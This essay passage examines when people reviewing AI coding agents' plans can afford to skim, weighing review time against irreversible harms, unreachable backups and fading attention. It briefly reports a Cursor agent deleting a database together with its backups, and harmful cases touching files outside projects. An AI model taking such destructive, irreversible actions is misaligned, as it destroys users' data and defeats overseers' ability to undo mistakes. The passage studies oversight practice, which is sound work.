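Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that shortcuts such as skimming are necessary adaptations, not laziness, because agents produce more than people can read. Some of their interviewees took more care when the stakes were higher. One was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a demonstration, while another read every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

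A simple calculation supports them. Suppose reading a plan takes r minutes, a share q of plans contain a flaw, reading reveals a flaw with probability d, and putting things right later takes u minutes. Reading saves time on average only if

q × d × u > r.

One practitioner in the Waypoint interviews said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. If reading takes five minutes and reveals half of all flaws, and a typical flaw wastes 30 minutes, reading is worthwhile only when more than a third of plans are flawed. If a flaw wastes a 40-hour week, reading is worthwhile when more than one plan in 240 is flawed. Skimming is the right choice for a lot of ordinary programming, where a developer can restore yesterday's version in a minute.

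However, u can be far larger than it looks at approval. Some effects, such as a payment to a fraudster or a leaked password, may have no remedy. In the file reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People with permanent losses are probably more likely to complain, so the true share may be lower. Even read-only access, which almost everyone in Salerno and colleagues' survey preferred to grant, can permanently expose a secret.

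Undoing a mistake also requires a copy that the agent can't reach. The Cursor agent deleted the backups along with the database. Git, which most developers use to keep old versions of their code, stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Git also doesn't cover files outside the project, which were involved in 42% of the harmful cases in the file reports.

Someone also has to notice the mistake, and people who skim a plan often rely on a later check to catch it. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees relied on the plan instead and barely reviewed the code, because "I already saw it in the markdown", meaning the plan. Either habit is reasonable if the other check is thorough. But if one person skims the plan because a colleague will read the code, and the colleague skims the code because someone approved the plan, nobody reads the details.

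Skimming may also become harder to stop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that oversight needs, and that people don't easily switch from quick to careful thinking in the middle of a task. Passi also co-wrote the study that defends shortcuts as necessary adaptations. Both views can be right, since a habit can save time every day and still leave someone unprepared for a plan that needs careful review. But much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation, and the survey respondents say that they do slow down for deletions. The testers' falling block rate suggests that slowing down is harder than people think.

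Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone and how, and require an extra confirmation when it can't. This would give overseers the information that the case for skimming depends on. But for a command like "python3 setup.py", the prompt could show this reliably only if a program had first inspected the script or restricted what it could do.
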